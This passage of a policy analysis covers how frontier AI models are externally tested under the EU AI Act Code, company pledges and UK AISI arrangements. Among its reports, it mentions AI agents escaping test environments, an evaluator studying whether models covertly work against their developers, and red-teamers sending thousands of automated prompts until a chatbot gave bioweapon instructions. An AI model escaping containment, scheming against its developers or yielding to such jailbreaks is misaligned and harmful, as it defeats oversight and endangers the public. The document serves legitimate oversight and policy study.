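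This arrangement is temporary. Once a harmonised standard is published, a developer could follow it instead of the Code. If the standard left out external evaluators, the most detailed duty to use them could lose much of its effect without any change to the Act.

### Who has signed

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code. The six most likely to have models with systemic risk are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The rest are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

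The Commission's list of signatories does not show which companies signed the Safety and Security Chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing this chapter is optional for a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk. The Code's external testing requirements therefore apply to far fewer companies than the list suggests.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It owes the same external tests as OpenAI or Google, but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. It had announced its decision before the first signatures became public, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported, and it was still outside a year later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. None of these companies escapes Article 55 if it offers a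 model with systemic risk in the EU.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before the 2025 date into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Before the 2027 deadline, it would be hard to punish a provider for not having one of these older models externally tested.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission acts through the AI Office, its department for general-purpose models, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Its mildest power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to request the documents that the Act obliges providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

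If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces both grounds. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This is a second route to external evaluation in the EU, in which the developer does not choose the evaluator or the terms.

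The access is also potentially deeper than under the Code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include everything the developer's own employees have, and more. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily offered employee-level access to their chosen evaluators in September 2026, whereas the Commission can demand it from any provider of a general-purpose model.

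The regulation also addresses some ways a developer could frustrate a test. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how fast the connection must be and how many queries it must handle. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

To find experts, the Commission can publish a call and keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Code does not list comparable signs of financial dependence. The most experienced private evaluators work with developers, often under contract, so a strict reading could rule out many of the people best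 able to do the work. But the regulation only obliges the Commission to consider these ties, which leaves it some discretion. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The Commission can ask for corrective measures under Article 93 after an evaluation, or in some cases without one. *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade site etailment, lists reducing risk and, in extreme cases, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

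The Commission also has an emergency power to order interim measures before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could block a launch, but only if it learned of the problem in time, and the Model Report may not arrive until release day. A developer might also challenge such an order in court. The Act authorises the regulation to set out arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fine proceedings, and an order to block a release arguably falls outside that authority.

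Fines are the last resort. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The Commission can impose a fine on four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence:

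- The provider infringed the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for information or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission can therefore fine a developer solely for refusing access to the Commission's own testers, but refusing access to a private evaluator is not one of the listed grounds for a fine.

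### One breach, from release to fine

Suppose the signatory in the earlier calendar releases its flagship model on 1 March 2027 without looking for an external evaluator. The model is clearly more capable than any earlier model, so neither of the Code's exceptions applies.

If the developer is honest, the AI Office should quickly notice that there was no evaluator, because the developer has to justify the absence in its Model Report, due by 22 March at the latest. A dishonest developer would claim that it had looked for an evaluator and failed to find one, or that the model was similarly safe. The AI Office might then learn the truth from an employee who uses the Office's whistleblower tool, or from evaluators who never saw the supposed public call. A downstream provider, meaning a business that builds the model into its own product, also has a right to complain under Article 89(2), as Mondaq's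 *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

The AI Office would then ask for records of the search, benchmark scores comparing the model with an older one, and the results of the in-house tests. Signatories have promised to keep their risk management records for at least ten years, so a company could not easily claim that it no longer had them. Many cases may end at this stage, with the developer agreeing to a late external test. That would not undo the breach, because the test was meant to inform the decision to release.

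The AI Office could use documents to prove that nobody outside the company had tested the model, without evaluating it under Article 92. But an evaluation could show how much the omission mattered. If the Commission's experts found a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, this would be strong evidence that the in-house tests fell short of Article 55. It would also help to justify restricting the model, which would probably be disproportionate if the only failing were the lack of external testing.

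To impose a fine, the Commission would open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer could see the documents behind them and would have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The rules set no overall deadline for a decision, but the Commission has only five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

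The Commission's main difficulty would be establishing a legal ground. A breach of the Code is not one of the four grounds, so the Commission would have to show that the developer infringed Article 55. The developer would presumably argue that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators and that its own tests were state of the art. The Commission could reply that the developer had chosen to demonstrate compliance through the Code, then departed from it without offering an adequate alternative.

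That reply is a good reason to demand more evidence from the developer, but it doesn't show that the in-house tests were inadequate. If those tests were thorough, it seems uncertain whether the developer would be fined just for lacking an external evaluator, but a fine is much more likely if the tests were also superficial.

A false answer would be easier to punish. If the developer told the AI Office about a search that never took place, the Commission could fine it for supplying misleading information without settling what Article 55 requires. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching Article 55. A developer that skipped the test is therefore probably safer admitting it than inventing an excuse.

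The Code does affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in a code of practice, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. A signatory that kept all its other commitments could reasonably ask for a reduction. But its signature also shows that it knew about the external test, which makes negligence easier to prove. Because the article refers to commitments "made", a company might claim credit just for signing, though it would be odd to reward a promise it then broke.

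Meta did not sign the Code and never promised an external test. The Commission could not cite a broken commitment against it, so on this duty a non-signatory may be better placed than a signatory that breaks its commitment. But Meta would get no credit for signing, and it would have to defend its whole approach to evaluation without relying on the Code.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's account gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more credible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

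Providers of general-purpose models must supply the information requested under Article 91, and failing to do so is a ground for a fine. The title of these requests, "Simple request for information", could suggest that companies were free to ignore them. A simple request carries no duty to answer for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but Article 91 contains no such category for general-purpose models.

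More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, but probably only a few had to explain their use of external evaluators. According to Mondaq, the requests sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A second set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not publish its recipients. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Some developers may have received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) attributes this explanation to Virkkunen.

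By 9 November the largest companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers about external experts. The previous Friday it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

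Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This is discouraging because some breaches are harder to notice. There may be nobody outside a company who knows that it skipped an external test, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves a victim who can complain.

By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine under Article 101. In an open letter in Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. The Commission has, however, been preparing to do its own testing. It is building secure test environments and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an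 Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

Four months of questions is not especially slow for a new regulator, and Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the powers, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces political pressure against early enforcement. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A first AI Act fine over outside testing, which the Act never mentions, would be awkward to defend against that charge.

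Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office work on AI safety. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 experts supports them. That is probably enough people to read a handful of companies' Model Reports carefully, but testing several frontier models a year at the depth the regulation allows would take much more work.

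Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to settle what counts as an "adequate number" of evaluators or a genuine search for one. But companies would then be helping to define a duty they have an interest in keeping light, and external evaluators, who have the opposite interest, do not become members by working under the Code.

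### Can anyone outside check?

There is little public evidence that signatories follow the external evaluation rules. The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, quoted earlier, are more loosely worded than the Code, but this does not show that the companies are in breach. The Code requires a signatory's framework to describe how outside input affects its decisions. The AI Office receives the complete framework within five business days, and that version may contain more than the public one. The companies' replies to the August requests would be better evidence, but these are confidential too.

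A company can leave out of its published Model Report summary whether anyone external tested the model. Researchers, customers and rival companies therefore can't tell whether a signatory met the external testing duty, used an exception to it or ignored it. Signing could then improve a company's reputation even if its conduct did not change.

The open letter makes a related complaint, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, computing power and similar matters. Publishing the reports would not be enough to verify them, because outsiders have no more means of checking a report than the AI Office has, and usually fewer.

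The case for confidentiality is that a full Model Report may reveal trade secrets or describe how to get past a model's safeguards. Developers would also probably write less candidly for the public than for a regulator. The AI Office can read the whole report, demand the records behind it and, if necessary, test the model with access that no journalist or academic would get. On this view, the public does not need to check compliance itself, just as patients do not read the confidential files on a new drug.

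That is a good argument for keeping test questions and detailed results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding whether an external test took place. A company could publish the evaluator's name, how many days it had and what kind of access it received without helping an attacker, except perhaps where the evaluator's work is classified. The Commission could also publish how many signatories had used each exception, without naming them. Neither the Act nor the Code appears to prevent this, and the counts would give outsiders a first idea of whether the exceptions are as rare as the drafters presumably intended.

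## Company pledges: the Seoul commitments of 2024 and their successors

Company pledges are not backed by an authority like the European Commission, which can at least question a company that skips an outside test. Their effect therefore depends largely on their wording and on how much a company minds public criticism.

The most widely signed pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. It also lists Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies,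 including the chip maker NVIDIA and the Chinese developer 01.AI, had joined by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### What the Seoul text asks for

Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Several passages in the commitments, some stronger than others, deal with outside parties.

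The firmest promise is to carry out external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, "for severe and novel threats". It appears in a list of current best practices that the companies commit to implement, without the qualifier "as appropriate". A company that never let outsiders attack its frontier models would therefore struggle to claim that it had kept this promise. But a few hours of testing by one contractor, using only the public chatbot, might be enough to satisfy it.

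Paragraph I is weaker. Companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it, and they "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". In effect, they promise to read any outside results that exist, but they don't have to arrange a test. The paragraph's examples of possible testers are independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies that those governments consider appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is the US government, so UK AISI has no special claim to test Google's models, although the UK helped to organise the pledge.

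In paragraph VIII, each company promises to explain "how, if at all" outside actors help to assess the risks of its models, judge its framework and check that the company follows it. A company could truthfully answer that outside actors play no part. The promise is still arguably more demanding than the EU Code in one respect, because the Code lets a signatory withhold from the public whether outsiders tested its model. It is unclear whether the explanation must cover each new model or could be a general paragraph in the framework.

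Under the Seoul commitments, the company decides almost everything about an outside test. The commitments set no minimum for access or time and do not define independence. A company must do its own assessment before deployment, but outside red-teaming can come later. Companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Neither the UK nor the South Korean government has a role in deciding whether a company has broken its commitments.

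### How many companies published a framework

The frameworks were due by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with published frameworks, although xAI's was a draft. All except Magic, a developer of coding models, were among the original 16 signatories.

METR counted 12 companies in December 2025, and the only addition was NVIDIA. Six of the original signatories were still missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. After the deadline passed, the pledge apparently had little effect on the companies that had missed it.

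The companies had also promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks whether AI companies keep their word, found that most of the 16 had failed to meet some part of their pledge. It named Meta and xAI, which had each published something, as well as Mistral.

Promises of outside testing are harder to count because they are heavily qualified. At least three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, include one in their frameworks, in the loose wording quoted earlier. None of the three commits to an outside test before every major release.

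### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave critics their clearest chance to test the consequences of a breach when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use the model for free, and Google advertised it as its most capable yet but published nothing about safety testing. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's capabilities and safety, because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken promises it made in Seoul and to the US government in 2023.

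Google later published a model card, and an update to it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They complained that the card was minimal and lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. They asked Google to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary who signed the letter, warned in an accompanying statement quoted by TIME that if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional, it could lead to a dangerous race to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards.

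Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI received the model only after the March release.

The critics' case is strong on disclosure. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to explain the role of outsiders, but for months it would not give a plain answer about UK AISI. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse, because anyone can use the model and the label doesn't change the risks of misuse. Google's best defence is that the Seoul text sets no deadline for these reports, so a late model card could still count as keeping the promise.

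The handover to UK AISI looks worse because it came too late to affect the launch, but it is harder to call a breach. The Seoul commitments did not include a promise to let UK AISI test models before release, and Google says other outsiders also tested this model. If any of them did so before 25 March, Google probably kept the red-teaming promise as worded.

The dispute brought Google some bad publicity five months after the model was released. People also learned who some of the testers were and when UK AISI got the model, which probably would not have become public otherwise. A pledge can therefore have some effect if journalists and politicians pursue it, but Google could keep the model on the market throughout and did not have to accept the timeline lawmakers wanted.

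### Employee-like access: the pledge

The pledges of September 2026 go much further on access. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) and of the process that trains them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces this part of the proposal. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for the other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

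This would combine a model test with an audit, and it would start during training. In most cases, the EU Code doesn't require companies to involve outsiders at that stage. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the pledge sound stronger than it is, because an AI company can end its agreement with an evaluator, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

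Anthropic and OpenAI soon disagreed with evaluators about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

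### What Anthropic and OpenAI have provided

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

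Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, and is developing three tiers of access with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions, while those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

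On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors, each with a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

| Evaluator | Task | Access or duration |
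|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Team of six for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
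| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models and test results |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to models and systems |

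This access goes far beyond the public interface, and Goodfire's work may be the first substantial outside use of white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. OpenAI may therefore have given its deepest technical access to the evaluator whose work most resembles ordinary contract work.

The programme falls short of Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Employees can also talk to colleagues and read internal messages, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor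 can use the company's Slack and only two of the four seem able to speak to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are reasonable on paper but may matter less if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI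 disputes this.

OpenAI tells its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce, for example, may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised to match employee-like access, and OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which commits it to much less.

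Anthropic has come closer to its pledge, though independence remains a problem there too. Gyges argued in September that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, that it has social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms give METR a good deal of freedom to publish, which partly answers the last objection, since expelling a critical evaluator would embarrass Anthropic. The terms don't resolve the concerns about social ties or staffing, and six people are not many for a company of Anthropic's size.

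Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture does not meet.

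### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the single-page accord commits the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

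The external reviewer assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is closer to an audit than to a model test, so it doesn't necessarily show what the model could help someone do. The board committee receives the reports, but the clause on auditors doesn't require the company to publish them, specify the reviewer's level of access, or set a date.

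The Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has asked in Fortune who will audit the auditors. A company could indeed hire almost any consultancy and claim to have complied.

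*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Its main advantage over the embedded-evaluator pledge is that Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI also signed it. Most of the visible progress by December had come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised more.

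### Whether pledges last

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but told Tech Monitor's readers, in a statement it quoted, that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Some regulation has followed. The EU Code and California's SB 53 both require a safety framework of the kind companies promised in Seoul, and SB 53's disclosure duty resembles the promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. Legislators can more easily require something that most large developers already do and have publicly endorsed.

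The resemblance does not prove that Seoul caused these laws. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so lawmakers could have copied the companies directly. But at the summit, 16 companies promised to adopt by a deadline what only a few had been doing, and this probably made the practice look like an industry norm.

Good evidence also shows that companies drop or narrow their pledges. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK institute the promised access. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is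 Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully done so when it released Claude 4 Opus under the third level in May 2025. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 version and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. The more detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised were still missing.

It is less clear that competition caused these lapses. A company may also drop a promise because it made it before understanding the problem, which is roughly Anthropic's explanation. Competition can even spread pledges, as when Altman matched Amodei's. It seems to do less to secure the demanding details, since OpenAI could share the credit for employee-like access in September and negotiate that access down by November.

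Only the undemanding parts of the Seoul commitments, publishing a framework and disclosing the role of outsiders, reached US law. The Accord states that it "may make sense to codify" its steps too. Outside audits of a company's controls are a plausible candidate, and Illinois has already legislated for yearly audits. Employee-like access is less likely to be codified, because it demands more of developers and even the companies that promised it have not agreed on what it means.

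## Pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI can test models before release only if developers agree, because no British law requires them to allow it. The promise behind the arrangement is vaguer than ministers and MPs have often suggested.

### The promise made at Bletchley

The British government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent and gave it the job of testing new types of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

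At the summit, political leaders met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they "recognised the importance" of working together to test new models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after deployment. The document, which is the chair's summary of the session, records no promise by any company to hand over a model. It also gives each government a growing role in the external evaluation of models developed in its own country, which for most leading developers is the United States.

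A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament went further, welcoming commitments from the companies present to work with the institute so it could test their frontier models before deployment. MPs and journalists later held developers to this promise, although it is much clearer in the government's account than in the summary of the session.

Since then, the institute has relied on memoranda and working arrangements with individual developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute the power to demand access to a model.

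### Access in 2024 and since

According to Politico, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the AI Security Institute the promised access by spring 2024. The AI Safety Newsletter noted that only Google DeepMind had shared its models before deployment, and that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The institute's first published technical results, announced in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, came from models already available to the public. This fits Politico's account but does not confirm it, since the institute may have kept any earlier results private.

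Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked the next government to name the developers that had refused access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called the arrangement "testing without teeth".

Access later improved. The institute tested models jointly with its US counterpart in 2024 and 2025, and by April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, according to a written answer by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. That total does not show how many of the tests took place before release. For individual models, the timing has varied a good deal:

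| Model | When UK AISI had access |
|---|---|
| Claude 3, 2024 | Not before release, according to Politico |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Only after the first public release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week of testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early access, start date not public |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Before release |
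| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access when the institute's director wrote to MPs that month |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Minister confirmed testing on 12 October |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

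Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That figure matches the time between Politico's report and the first press report that access was back, so it probably understates the institute's wait for Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he did not list them all. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

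Critics worried in 2024 that developers would refuse to give the institute access. In 2026 a foreign government asked developers to refuse it, and at least one company seems to have complied. The institute's good relations with developers were little help against such a request.

### What is public about the arrangements

The access agreements are unpublished, so outsiders have to infer their contents from test reports, ministers' answers and interviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly take part, but it is less clear which other developers do, and on what terms.

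The institute tests safeguards as well as capabilities. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, four of the institute's experts were trying to make a chatbot give instructions for building a biological weapon. It had refused at first, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Safeguards have to be switched on for this kind of test. There is no public rule on whether developers must also supply a helpful-only version, which is one that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

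There is no published minimum testing time either. The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring. Even a short test can therefore find a weakness in the safeguards, though it cannot rule out others.

The institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times. They may therefore have less of this information than the EU Code requires for an ordinary private evaluator, and less than Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level.

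The institute publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delay a report or remove parts of it, or whether the institute would announce that a company had refused to take part. Most known refusals became public through journalists or parliamentary committees.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

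The institute's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test single skills, whereas a real attack requires combining many.

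The second kind of test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The evaluators gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

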